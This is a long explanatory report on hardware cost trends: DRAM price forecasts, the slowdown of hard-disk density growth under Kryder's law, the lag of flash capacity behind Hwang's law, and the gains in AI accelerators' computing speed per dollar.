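On 18 November 2026, TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% in successive quarters of 2027, or 8–31% over the year. Within ten days it had lowered its outlook. According to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026), its new central forecast was that prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. The fall could begin a quarter earlier if server purchases slowed more sharply.

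The change was due to several possible threats to demand. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) lists the effect of the US midterm elections on data-centre construction, a possible cut in Nvidia's financing for smaller AI cloud companies, and new US restrictions on advanced chips. Some Chinese cloud companies had already cut their planned purchases of server memory. North American companies quickly bought most of that memory, so the market stayed tight but depended more on a few customers.

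Supply was also starting to respond. TrendForce expected bit production to grow strongly from 2026 to 2028 as makers added capacity and moved to finer processes. The Chinese maker CXMT was expanding, and its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about eight times that of a year earlier. Stockpiling could make a later fall in prices steeper, because customers with reserves can stop buying for a while.

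Others argue that the market has changed permanently. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that long-term agreements will reduce price swings and keep makers' profit margins above the average of past cycles. Micron has agreements worth at least $100 billion, backed by $22 billion in customers' deposits and letters of credit. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, expects demand to exceed supply even beyond 2030. Memory makers benefit from such predictions because customers who fear a long shortage sign larger contracts.

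The agreements offer less protection than their size suggests. Micron forecast revenue of about $50 billion for one quarter in the summer of 2026, so its guaranteed minimum equals about two quarters of sales at that rate. 박 reports that long-term agreements covered about half of purchases in the fourth quarter, and ceilings in such agreements slow price rises during a shortage. The agreements may therefore spread a fall over a longer period without preventing it. The deposits also help pay for the factories that would eventually end the shortage.

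DRAM prices will probably fall eventually, because they are far above production costs and makers can earn a great deal by expanding. When they will fall is much less certain, given how wrong TrendForce's forecasts were in late 2025. There is a stronger case that prices will fall less than they did in the past, because density now grows so slowly.

A slump as deep as the one in the mid-1990s would not restore the old trend. If the contract price of DDR5 fell 60% from its September 2026 level of $24 a gigabyte, it would still be $9.60, more than three times the 2024 price. To return by 2030 to a trend of falling steadily by 12% a year from 2024, the price would have to drop by about 94%, to roughly $1.40. That is probably less than it cost Micron to make a gigabyte in 2026, so makers would need to cut production costs as well as accept lower margins.

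## Hard disks and Kryder's law

For about thirty years, the price per bit of disk storage fell by at least 30% a year, mainly because makers kept fitting more bits on each square inch of disk surface. This density grew about 60% a year between 1990 and 2005, but has grown only about 11% a year since around 2010.

### What the 2005 article reported

The law takes its name from *Kryder's Law*, an August 2005 Scientific American profile of Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. According to the article, the first disk drive stored 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956. Drives stored about 100 million around 1990, and in 2005 Seagate began shipping drives that stored 110 billion. The article gives no doubling time, but its figures imply the doubling times below.

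| Period | Growth in density | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1990 | 50,000-fold | 37% | 2.2 years |
| 1990–2005 | 1,100-fold | 60% | 1.5 years |
| 1956–2005 | 55-million-fold | 44% | 1.9 years |

Later accounts often get this wrong. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) spreads the growth since 1956 over 41 years instead of 49, and says that under the law, density more than doubles every two years. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal et al., 2012) cites the original article for a doubling roughly every two years. That rate fits the whole period but not the 15 years of fast growth that impressed people at the time. The original article also exaggerates when it calls a doubling of processor speed every 18 months "a snail's pace" by comparison, since its own figures show disk density doubling every 18 months too.

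Kryder's law got its name at the end of the fastest period of growth in disk density. Kryder himself expected slower growth. He told the magazine that drives would reach 400 or 500 gigabits per square inch within four years, which works out to 38% to 46% a year.

### The 2009 projection

In 2009 Kryder and Chang Soo Kim published a forecast for 2020. They assumed density would keep growing 40% a year, which multiplies it by 40 in eleven years. A drive with two 2.5-inch platters (spinning disks) would then hold about 40 terabytes (TB) and cost about $40.

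| | Projected for 2020 | Sold in 2020 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per square inch | 10 trillion | about 1.2 trillion | 8-fold |
| Capacity of a two-platter 2.5-inch drive | 40 TB | 2 TB | 20-fold |
| Price per terabyte | $1 | about $20 | 20-fold |

The actual density is an estimate based on TechRadar's *HDD will beat SSD on capacity as 80TB hard drives loom*, which describes new platters with 5 to 6 trillion bits per square inch as four to five times denser than those on sale. The price is also an estimate. Backblaze, a backup company that buys disks in bulk, paid about $25 a terabyte in 2017, and a large drive cost about $16.50 a terabyte in 2025.

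The projected density and capacity are inconsistent, which partly explains why capacity fell further short of its projection than density did. A 2.5-inch platter is 65 millimetres across, so the four sides of two platters have a total area of at most 21 square inches. At 10 trillion bits per square inch, they would hold about 26 TB, not the projected 40 TB.

Physically larger drives also fell far short of the projection. The highest-capacity hard drive in 2020 held 18 TB on nine 3.5-inch platters, according to StorageNewsletter's *SSDs at 30TB and More*. Each platter held 2 TB, a tenth of the 20 TB projected for a platter with less than half the area.

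The forecast was clearly failing by 2014. The Register reported that year that 2.5-inch platters held about 0.5 TB, so their capacity would have had to grow 85% a year to reach 20 TB by 2020.

### Why smaller bits lose their data

A disk's surface is a thin film of tiny magnetic grains. Each bit is a patch of grains, and the drive reads it by sensing which way they are magnetised. A patch with too few grains has ragged edges and gives a noisy signal, so makers have to shrink the grains to pack bits more closely.

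Heat can flip the magnetisation of a small grain at random. The average time before this happens is

τ = τ₀·e^(KV/kT)

Here V is the grain's volume, K is the energy per unit of volume needed to reverse its magnetisation, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. The constant τ₀ is about a billionth of a second. If KV is 60 times kT, a grain keeps its direction for about 3.6 billion years on average. Halving each grain's volume to double the density reduces the ratio to 30 and the average time to about three hours.

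A material with twice the K would restore the stability. But the magnetic field needed to write a bit rises roughly in proportion to K, and the write head's material limits the field it can produce. Makers therefore reach a point where any grain small enough for the next density target is either too unstable to keep its data or too hard to write.

In 2005 the industry was about to postpone this problem by switching to perpendicular recording, which magnetises the grains at right angles to the surface instead of along it. This lets the head apply a stronger field, so makers could use smaller grains of a harder material. Like other changes of recording method, it gave a limited improvement, and further progress needed another method.

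### Heat-assisted recording and the drives of 2026

That method is heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). Heise's *Seagate Mozaic 4+* explains that a laser in the write head briefly heats a spot on the disk to more than 400 °C, which reduces the magnetic field needed to write there. After the head writes the bit, the spot cools and becomes stable again. Makers can therefore use materials that would be too difficult to write to when cold. Shilov's *The Road to 80 TB HDDs* (2020) describes platters coated with very small grains of an iron-platinum alloy that resist changes in magnetisation several times as strongly as earlier coatings.

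The 2005 article already listed HAMR among Seagate's research projects. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote that industry roadmaps had once scheduled it to replace ordinary perpendicular recording by early 2010, but that it had proved "vastly more difficult and expensive than was predicted". Seagate began shipping HAMR drives in volume only in 2024, about 14 years late, with a 30 TB model (company announcement on TechPowerUp). In slides from 2025, Seagate engineers wrote that a technology usually goes from laboratory demonstration to product within five years (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025, in *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution*).

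While they waited, makers increased capacity by adding platters, which costs more than fitting more bits on each one. They also introduced shingled recording, which overlaps neighbouring tracks like roof tiles. This saves space, but changing a track means rewriting the tracks that overlap it, so it suits data that rarely changes. AnandTech's *Western Digital 20 TB HDD* describes a nine-platter shingled drive with about 2.2 TB per platter.

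The largest hard disk in production in 2026 is Seagate's 44 TB HAMR drive. Seagate (2026) announced in March that it was shipping the drive in volume to two large cloud companies. StorageReview's *WD Bets 8x Bandwidth Beats More Terabytes as 40TB UltraSMR Starts Shipping* (2026) reports that HAMR drives made up about 40% of the data-centre capacity Seagate was shipping by June. Western Digital was selling a 40 TB shingled drive without HAMR and planned a 44 TB HAMR drive for the first half of 2027. Toshiba, the only other remaining maker, was sending customers samples of 30 to 34 TB drives and had no HAMR product.

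HAMR has not restored the old growth rate so far. With shingled recording, the 44 TB drive stores 4.4 TB on each of its ten platters. That is twice the capacity per platter of shingled drives from about six years earlier, or growth of 12% a year. The new drive holds slightly more than the 40 TB projected for 2020, but it needs ten large platters instead of the projected two small ones.

Makers' plans assume faster growth. Western Digital's roadmap has a 100 TB drive with 14 platters in 2029. Each platter would have to hold about 7.1 TB, compared with 4 TB in its 2027 drive, an increase of 33% a year. Seagate's record gives some reason to doubt such plans. In 2020 the company expected to have 50 TB drives in 2026, according to TechPowerUp (AleksandarK, in *Seagate*). It now expects to ship them in 2028, as 快科技's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026) reports from the company's July earnings call.

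### Floods, mergers and margins

*The Medium-Term Prospects for Long-Term Storage Systems* (Rosenthal, 2016) shows that the decline in disk prices had slowed in 2010. Many people first noticed the slowdown after the October 2011 floods in Thailand, which knocked out about 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity. Prices roughly doubled almost immediately, and by mid-2012 they were still about 60% above their pre-flood level.

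The disk industry was also consolidating. Seagate and Western Digital had more than 85% of the market by 2012, and less competition let them keep higher margins after the shortage. Rosenthal and colleagues put Western Digital's margin at about 6% before the floods and 16% afterwards. With unchanged costs, that increase in margin alone would raise prices by 12%.

Their figures for Seagate, a rise from 3% to 37%, probably mix two measures. *Seagate HAMRing customers* (Mellor, 2026) gives the company's 2012 net income as $2.9 billion on revenue of $14.9 billion, a net margin of 19%. The 37% looks more like a gross margin, which is calculated before subtracting research, administration and taxes.

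In *Bits per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (2012), Rosenthal reports that density growth accounted for about three quarters of the fall in price per gigabyte over two decades. A 40% annual increase in density cuts the cost per bit by 29% a year if a platter costs the same to make. If the three-quarters share is measured on a logarithmic scale, the total price fall would have been about 36% a year. Rosenthal suggests that the remaining quarter came from larger production volumes, better manufacturing and shrinking margins. By 2012 all three had reversed, since fewer drives were selling, HAMR was hard to manufacture and margins had risen.

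A flood or a higher margin raises the price once, but slower density growth reduces the decline in every later year.

Rosenthal estimated that disk storage in 2014 cost more than seven times what it would have if prices had kept falling at their pre-2010 rate. He projected that if prices fell 10% to 20% a year from 2014, disks in 2020 would cost 130 to 300 times what the old trend implied. Those ratios require prices to have been falling about 50% a year before 2010, which is faster than the 30% to 40% that he and others usually quoted for the previous thirty years. If the old trend was 40% a year, 2014 prices were only about three times the trend level.

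His forecast of the new rate was good. The price Backblaze paid for disks fell 16% a year, from about $50 a terabyte in 2013 to about half that in 2017.

### What the slowdown did to archives

Archives need to store data for decades and replace their disks every few years. When disk prices fell quickly, later replacements cost so little that an archive able to pay for a few years of storage could assume it could afford storage forever.

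A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the rate. Suppose an archive spends $1,000 on disks, replaces them every four years with the same capacity, and earns 2% a year after inflation on the money it sets aside. If prices fall by a fraction r each year after inflation, the sum it needs at the start is

$1,000/(1 − ((1 − r)/1.02)⁴)

| Fall in disk prices per year | Money needed to buy disks forever |
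|---|---|
| 40% | $1,136 |
| 20% | $1,609 |
| 10% | $2,539 |
| 5% | $4,040 |

At 40% a year, all later replacements together add only 14% to the cost of the first purchase. At 10%, they add more than 150%, and a small error in the forecast rate changes the total much more.

Rosenthal and colleagues built a fuller model that included running costs, the cost of moving data to new disks, and changing interest rates. They warned that they had not checked it against real archives, but it showed the same pattern: the money needed varied little across historical rates of price decline and rose steeply at the slower rates they expected. They also tested a one-year doubling of disk prices like the one after the floods. The doubling made little difference when prices were otherwise falling fast but a great deal when they were falling slowly, especially if it came just as the archive had to replace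 its disks.

Amazon's basic charge for cloud storage fell only from 15 cents per gigabyte a month in 2006 to 12.5 cents in 2012, about 3% a year, while disks became much cheaper. Customers who wanted to leave had to pay to transfer their data out, so Amazon had little reason to cut its prices.

### Prices up to 2026

Disk prices rose sharply from 2025 because AI data centres needed large amounts of storage. In June 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row (cited in TechNews, *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大*, 2026). Makers were supplying data centres first, which left too few ordinary drives for other buyers.

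The retail price of an 8 TB hard drive doubled from roughly $200 in September 2025 to about $400, or $50 a terabyte, a year later, according to Gear Live (2026). The price of a 30 TB drive rose even more, from $495 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1,216 in August 2026, according to a VDURA index cited in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* (2026). VDURA sells storage systems that combine disks with flash.

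The makers' accounts show a much smaller rise in the average price. The table uses Seagate's results for the quarter that ended in early July 2026, as reported by StorageReview and Mellor. The previous year's revenue and capacity are calculated from the growth rates they give. An exabyte is a million terabytes.

| Seagate | Same quarter in 2025 | Quarter ending July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.44 billion | $3.63 billion |
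| Capacity shipped | 163 exabytes | 218 exabytes |
| Revenue per terabyte | $15.0 | $16.7 |
| Gross margin | 37.4% | 52.3% |
| Cost per terabyte | $9.4 | $7.9 |

Seagate's average price rose only 11%, and Western Digital's rose 18% by the same calculation. Both companies sell about 90% of their capacity to data centres, mostly under long-term agreements, so retail prices are a poor guide to what the largest customers pay. Seagate's cost per terabyte fell by about 16%, so technology was still making disks cheaper to produce, and the higher price increased the company's margin. Even so, the production cost in 2026 was about eight times the retail price projected for 2020.

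Archives without such agreements had to pay the higher prices. *The AI Hard Drive Shortage* (404 Media, May 2026) reported that the Internet Archive, Wikimedia and university researchers were struggling to find or afford drives. Brewster Kahle, the Internet Archive's founder, said that the 28 to 30 TB drives the archive preferred were unavailable or very expensive, according to Network World's *Hard drive shortage affecting enterprise storage needs* (2026).

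The shortage may last several years. By July, Seagate had sold nearly all the data-centre drives it expected to make through 2028, and some customers were asking about 2029. Loynds (2026), in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*, adds that disrupted helium supplies threatened to push prices higher. Makers fill large drives with helium because it creates less drag on the platters than air, which lets them fit more platters in each drive.

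Toshiba plans to double its hard disk production capacity in 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom*). If competition eventually brought Seagate's margin back to its 2025 level, its average price would fall to about $12.70 a terabyte, even with no further cut in production cost.

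## Flash memory and Hwang's law

Hwang's law states that the number of bits on a flash memory chip doubles every year. Samsung's announcements matched it from 1999 to 2007, but the next doubling took four years. Chip capacity has grown only about 23% a year since then.

The law is named after Hwang Chang-gyu, who ran Samsung's chip business. Samsung's press releases differ on whether he first presented it in 2001 or 2002. Hwang (2003), in *Nanotechnology enables a new memory growth model*, stated it as "a twofold increase per year in memory density". Chipmakers often use "density" for the capacity of a whole chip, which is what Samsung's record for the law tracks. Hwang expected phones and digital cameras to drive demand for flash while growth in demand for computer DRAM slowed. He also thought flash was easy to shrink and could store several bits in each cell.

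### Eight doublings in eight years

The capacities up to 2004 come from *Industry's First 60-Nanometer 8-Gigabit NAND Flash Memory* (2004), a Samsung announcement that quotes Hwang. The 2005 figure comes from *Samsung unveils world's first 16-gigabit NAND flash memory chip* (2005), and the last two come from Kim, in *Samsung Unveils World's First 64-Gigabit Flash Memory Chip*.

| Announced | Capacity of one chip | Production |
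|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 256 megabits | |
| 2000 | 512 megabits | |
| 2001 | 1 gigabit | |
| 2002 | 2 gigabits | over 10 million a month in 2004 |
| 2003 | 4 gigabits | planned by early 2005 |
| 2004 | 8 gigabits | on sale by mid-2007 |
| 2005 | 16 gigabits | |
| 2006 | 32 gigabits | planned for 2007 |
| 2007 | 64 gigabits | planned for late 2009 |

Capacity grew 256-fold, or eight doublings. Smaller cells accounted for only part of this growth. James (2007), in *Samsung's NAND Flash evolution*, compared Samsung chips that his company had taken apart. The area of each cell fell from about 0.04 square micrometres in a 2-gigabit chip to about 0.016 in an 8-gigabit one, a 2.5-fold reduction. The newer chip also stored two bits in each cell instead of one, so it held four times as much data in about a fifth less total cell area.

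### Announcements and products

Samsung's record of keeping up with Hwang's law is based on chips it announced before they became products. The densest chip in James's comparison held 8 gigabits, although Samsung had announced a 32-gigabit chip the year before. In 2007, Samsung said it would mass-produce its 64-gigabit chip in 2009.

A constant delay would not change the growth rate, but this delay grew. Samsung (2013) dates its 64-gigabit, three-bit-per-cell chip to 2010, when the company expected it to replace 32-gigabit chips, according to TechPowerUp. If the 4-gigabit chip reached production on schedule in early 2005, the capacity of chips in production doubled about every 16 months between then and 2010, which was still very fast but slower than the law's rate.

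Hwang also led Samsung, the company whose announcements confirmed his law. Samsung could decide when to reveal a laboratory chip, and an annual announcement was good publicity. Like Moore's law, Hwang's law may also have become a public target that engineers worked to meet. The unbroken run of doublings is therefore weaker evidence of a natural rate of progress than the same run in products from several competing companies would be.

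### The 128-gigabit chip

Hwang's law required a 128-gigabit chip in 2008. Intel and Micron, two of Samsung's rivals, announced the first one on 6 December 2011 and planned mass production for the first half of 2012 (*Intel, Micron Extend NAND Flash Technology Leadership*, 2011).

SanDisk and Toshiba developed another 128-gigabit chip together. SanDisk said products using it had begun shipping in late 2011, while Toshiba (2012) dated mass production to February 2012. Samsung began mass-producing its own in April 2013.

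The gap between announcements was about 50 months instead of 12. Samsung's production slowed less abruptly, since its 128-gigabit chip came two and a half to three years after its 64-gigabit chip of 2010.

The computer scientist Jim Gray reported that Hwang had meanwhile extended his forecast and now expected yearly doubling to continue until 2012. That would multiply the capacity of the 32-gigabit chip by 64, to 2,048 gigabits (256 gigabytes). Gray found this "hard to credit" but noted that Samsung had kept up so far. In April 2012 the largest flash chip held 128 gigabits, according to *128Gb 3-Bit Per Cell NAND Flash Memory on 19nm Technology* (Kamei, Li and colleagues, 2012). The forecast was 16 times too high, an error of four doublings.

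A slump in the memory market probably contributed to the delay. The average price of flash fell 30% in the third quarter of 2008 (TrendForce, *DRAMeXchange reports 3Q08 NAND Flash ASP declines 30%*, 2008). By February 2009 Samsung had a new head of chips, Kwon Oh-hyun, and planned to cut chip investment by as much as half (Kim, *Chip Market to Remain Down*, 2009). But the slump can't explain all of the delay, because Kwon said research budgets would not change, and no rival announced a 128-gigabit chip for almost three more years.

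### Too few electrons, too close together

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra conductor, the floating gate, surrounded by insulator. To write a bit, the chip applies a high voltage that makes electrons tunnel through the insulator onto the floating gate, where they stay when the power is off. Their charge changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and the chip reads the cell by checking that voltage.

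A smaller floating gate holds fewer electrons. *Advanced Flash Technology Status, Scaling Trends & Implications to Enterprise SSD Technology* (Yoon and Tressler, 2012) projected fewer than 100 per cell in the chips of 2013. Losing ten electrons removes 1% of the charge from a cell that holds a thousand, but 10% from a cell that holds a hundred. The insulator can't get much thinner to compensate, because electrons would leak through it. *Review on Non-Volatile Memory with High-k Dielectrics* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2014) puts the insulator's minimum thickness at about 6 nanometres and describes random variation in such small numbers of electrons as the likely ultimate limit.

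Neighbouring cells also interfere with each other. The charge on one floating gate shifts the turn-on voltage of the next, and the effect grows as the gap between them narrows. Toshiba reduced this interference in its 128-gigabit chip by leaving air gaps between cells and writing data in three increasingly precise steps. These measures made the chip more complicated and only postponed the problem. Makers stopped shrinking flat cells at around 15 nanometres. When 25-nanometre flash was new, an analyst had predicted a limit of 15 or 16 nanometres in IEEE Spectrum's *Intel and Micron Double the Capacity of Flash Memory*.

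### More bits in each cell

Makers can raise capacity without shrinking cells by distinguishing more levels of charge in each cell. A cell needs 2 levels to store one bit, 4 for two bits and 8 for three. The last column below is calculated for an assumed 100 electrons between the lowest level and the highest.

| Bits per cell | Charge levels | Capacity gained by the last bit | Electrons between neighbouring levels |
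|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 33 |
| 3 | 8 | 50% | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | 33% | 7 |

Each extra bit stored in a cell adds less capacity than the one before and roughly halves the margin for error. Grupp, Davis and Swanson repeatedly wrote to and erased 45 chips from six makers for their 2012 paper, *The Bleak Future of NAND Flash Memory*. Each additional bit per cell made writing about four times slower and cut the number of times a cell could be rewritten by a factor of 10 to 20.

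They also projected that a solid-state drive with 96 chips would hold at most about 1.4 terabytes, with three bits per cell, if makers kept shrinking flat cells to 6.5 nanometres. They concluded that the cost per bit of general-purpose enterprise drives would stagnate. A drive with 96 of the 2-terabit chips that SK hynix began mass-producing in August 2025 would hold about 25 terabytes. Their measurements of flat cells were sound, but their model could not represent a change in the chip's shape.

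### Stacking the cells

Toshiba proposed stacking flash cells vertically in 2007, and Samsung began selling chips built this way in August 2013. Samsung's first vertical flash chip had 24 layers of cells, according to its announcement on TechPowerUp. The factory deposits the layers one after another, then etches holes through the whole stack and lines them with the materials that make up the cells. A single pattern of holes creates cells in every layer at once. Samsung also replaced the floating gate with an insulating film that traps electrons where they land, which reduces interference.

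Stacking cells vertically let manufacturers make them larger again. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) attributes the lower interference in vertical flash to larger features and wider spacing.

The first vertical chip held 128 gigabits, no more than the flat chips already on sale, but makers could now add layers. By August 2026, Samsung had unveiled a chip with more than 400 layers (Song, 2026, *SamsungElectronics' V10 NAND Breaks Through 400-Layer Mark*). That is about 17 times as many as in 2013, or growth of 24% a year.

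Capacity per chip grew at a similar rate. It doubled four times in the thirteen and a half years between the 128-gigabit chips of February 2012 and SK hynix's 2-terabit chip. That is one doubling every 3.4 years, or 23% a year. The capacity Hwang had forecast for 2012 arrived about 13 years late.

Bit density grew somewhat faster than capacity per chip because chips became smaller. SanDisk's 128-gigabit chip measured 170 square millimetres, so it stored 0.75 gigabits per square millimetre. At a 2025 conference, Samsung described a 1-terabit chip with over 400 layers that stored 28 gigabits per square millimetre, also with three bits per cell. If the 2026 product matches that figure, density rose 37-fold in about fourteen and a half years, or 28% a year. *NAND Flash Monopoly Broken?* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) gives a similar growth rate of 30% a year since vertical flash appeared.

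The stacked cells are much larger than the flat ones. Each of the 400 layers stores about 0.07 gigabits per square millimetre, roughly a tenth as much as the flat chip of 2012, so the first ten or so layers only made up for the larger cells.

Sceptics repeatedly underestimated how many layers could be stacked. Yoon and Tressler doubted in 2012 that stacking would work well beyond 45 layers, and in 2016 some experts expected a limit near 300, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Is There A Limit To The Number of Layers In 3D-NAND?*.

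### Why each layer adds cost

Adding a fixed number of layers gives a smaller percentage gain each time. Bajikar points out in *WFE Intensity Step-up* (2022) that going from 32 to 64 layers doubled the bits on a wafer, but going from 96 to 128 increased them by only a third. Makers have to keep doubling the number of layers to keep doubling capacity.

Each layer also needs its own deposition steps, and a taller stack takes longer to etch. In a hypothetical example, a wafer costs $1,500 plus $10 per layer.

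| Layers | Cost of a wafer | Cost per layer of cells | Saving from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $1,820 | $56.90 | |
| 64 | $2,140 | $33.40 | 41% |
| 128 | $2,780 | $21.70 | 35% |
| 256 | $4,060 | $15.90 | 27% |
| 512 | $6,620 | $12.90 | 19% |

The fixed cost spreads over more layers, but the cost per layer can never fall below $10. In practice, each added layer tends to cost more as the stack gets taller. The holes in a 128-layer chip were 6 to 8 micrometres deep and about 120 nanometres wide. Maarten Rosmeulen of the Belgian research centre imec told Semiconductor Engineering that better equipment could etch deeper holes but not faster. Applied Materials, which makes such equipment, says the thicker mask needed for a taller stack makes the hole deeper still.

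Samsung builds the stack in three parts and joins them, to avoid etching through all 400 layers at once. It makes the supporting circuits on a separate wafer and bonds the two wafers. These methods save area and make the height possible, but they add steps.

If layers were thinner, more of them would fit in the same height. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical NAND in a Ferroelectric-driven Paradigm Shift*, put the thickness of a layer and its insulation at about 40 nanometres, so 400 layers are about 16 micrometres tall. Writing a cell takes more than 20 volts, and thinner insulation between layers can break down at that voltage. They propose adding a ferroelectric material, which stays electrically polarised after the voltage is removed and would allow writing at lower voltages. They think this could make more than 1,000 layers possible, but the approach is still at the research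 stage.

Bajikar estimates that the equipment for a given output of wafers cost 1.5 times as much for vertical flash as for flat flash in about 2015, and 2.2 times as much by 2021. Kioxia's *The Layers Race* (2020) gives a ratio of five to six, perhaps because the company counts spending differently. On Bajikar's figures, equipment cost per wafer rose about 6.6% a year. If the whole cost of a wafer rose that fast while density grew 30% a year, the production cost per bit fell about 18% a year, a rate that would halve it in three and a half years.

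### Flash prices through 2026

Flash used to get cheaper much faster than that. Grupp and colleagues report that its cost per bit historically fell by 40% to 50% a year, although prices levelled off during 2011.

Prices since then are hard to compare because different series cover different products. Stanford's series, for example, tracks the cheapest consumer drive and leaves out the enterprise drives that data centres buy.

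| Date | Product | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | Bare 128-gigabit chips, estimate | $0.28–0.35 |
| Late 2012 | Solid-state drives | about $4 |
| Mid-2023 | Cheapest consumer drives | about $0.04 |
| August 2026 | Enterprise drives | about $0.75 |

The chip estimate comes from the analyst Jim Handy, in Engadget's *SanDisk makes 128-gigabit flash chip, crams three bits per cell* (2012). Engadget calls it a price, but it is probably closer to production cost, because Yoon and Tressler put finished drives at about $4 a gigabyte later that year. The low 2023 price came during a glut.

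The 2026 figure comes from the VDURA index reported by Tom's Hardware, in which hard disks cost about 4 cents per gigabyte and enterprise flash drives cost 18.6 times as much. In late 2012 the ratio was about ten. Over that period, flash prices per gigabyte fell more slowly than hard disk prices, by about 11% a year compared with roughly 15%, because the shortage caused by AI data centres had sharply raised flash prices by 2026.

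Enterprise drives always cost more than the cheapest consumer ones, so the table does not show a 19-fold rise since 2023. GeekRadar reported in November 2026 that flash could start getting cheaper about a year before DRAM. TrendForce's DRAM forecast would put that in early 2027.

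## Computing power per dollar in AI chips

An AI accelerator, such as a data-centre GPU or Google's TPU, combines logic circuits with stacks of DRAM. By the 2020s, transistors were getting cheaper only slowly, and so was memory before its price rose. Yet studies covering the years up to 2025 find that a dollar bought 30% to 50% more peak computing speed each year. Much of the gain came from changing how chips do arithmetic, and part of that change can't be repeated many more times.

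### How fast price-performance has improved

In 2022 the research organisation Epoch AI calculated the speed per dollar, in 32-bit arithmetic, of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all the models, every 2.07 years for 26 models that AI researchers had used, and every 2.95 years for the best-value model in each month. Epoch suspected that the rate for the researchers' models was faster partly because laboratories had switched to better GPUs.

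Epoch AI's latest estimate covers 24 accelerators sold from 2023 to 2025. It divides the total speed of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, so a chip that sells well counts for more. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only Nvidia's data-centre models and uses their launch prices.

| Study | Chips | Price | Speed | Growth per year | Doubling time |
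|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | One per model | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years (95% interval 2.2–2.7) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Launch price, not adjusted for inflation | 16-bit where available | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, latest | 24 accelerators, 2023–2025 | Estimated purchase price, 2025 dollars | Operations × bits | 49% | 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4–2.3) |

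The rising rates don't prove that progress has sped up, because the studies measure different things. The latest period is also short, and growth within it was uneven. Speed per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Epoch's latest measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score at either length. But Nvidia's B300 is 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and Epoch's score for it fits the 4-bit speed. Between the first and last quarters, speed per dollar grew about 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher, at 49%, because the first quarter's chips were better value than those of the next three quarters. Scoring the B300 at 8 bits would lower the 40% rate to about 30%, close to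 the rate in the 2022 study.

### Where the speed came from

The table follows Nvidia's main data-centre chips, using the company's specifications. Speeds are peak rates in trillions of operations per second. They leave out a feature that doubles the speed when at least half the numbers are zero. The last two columns use the shortest floating-point format the chip supports. (Floating-point numbers store some digits and a scale, like scientific notation.)

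| Chip | Year | Transistors | 16-bit speed | Shortest format | Speed in that format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 billion | 21 | 16-bit | 21 |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 billion | 125 | 16-bit | 125 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 billion | 312 | 16-bit | 312 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 989 | 8-bit | 1,979 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 billion | 2,250 | 4-bit | 9,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 208 billion | 2,250 | 4-bit | 14,000 |

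From the P100 to the B300, speed rose 106-fold at 16 bits and about 660-fold in each chip's shortest format. The larger figure is the product of three gains:

- The chip had 13.6 times as many transistors.
- Each transistor contributed 7.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second, mostly thanks to specialised matrix circuits.
- Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers made the chip another 6.2 times as fast.

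More than half of the improvement in arithmetic per transistor came in a single year. Between the P100 and the V100, speed rose almost sixfold while the transistor count rose by 38%. The V100 introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply and add matrices (grids of numbers). In each clock cycle, an ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition, while a V100 Tensor Core does 64 of each by multiplying two four-by-four matrices and adding a third. Each number fetched for multiplication is used four times, so the chip uses a smaller share of its area and energy for handling instructions and moving data.

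Matrix circuits suit AI because most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. But chipmakers can switch from general cores to matrix circuits only once. In the eight years after the V100, 16-bit arithmetic speed per transistor rose only 1.8-fold, and the rest of the gain in 16-bit speed came from a tenfold increase in the number of transistors.

Prices rose too, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed. Epoch estimates that the GB300, which pairs B300 GPUs with an Nvidia CPU, costs 5.5 times as much per GPU as the P100 did at launch, after adjusting for inflation. At 16 bits, speed per dollar rose about 19-fold in nine years, or 39% a year. In each chip's shortest number format, it rose 120-fold, or 70% a year.

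### Why numbers can't keep getting shorter

When the length of each number in bits is halved, the same wires and memory can handle twice as many numbers, and a circuit that multiplies them needs far fewer transistors. Shorter numbers are less precise, since a 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16.

Chipmakers make up for some of this loss by giving each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. A program can also keep more digits for the steps that need them, though it then gets less of the advertised speed.

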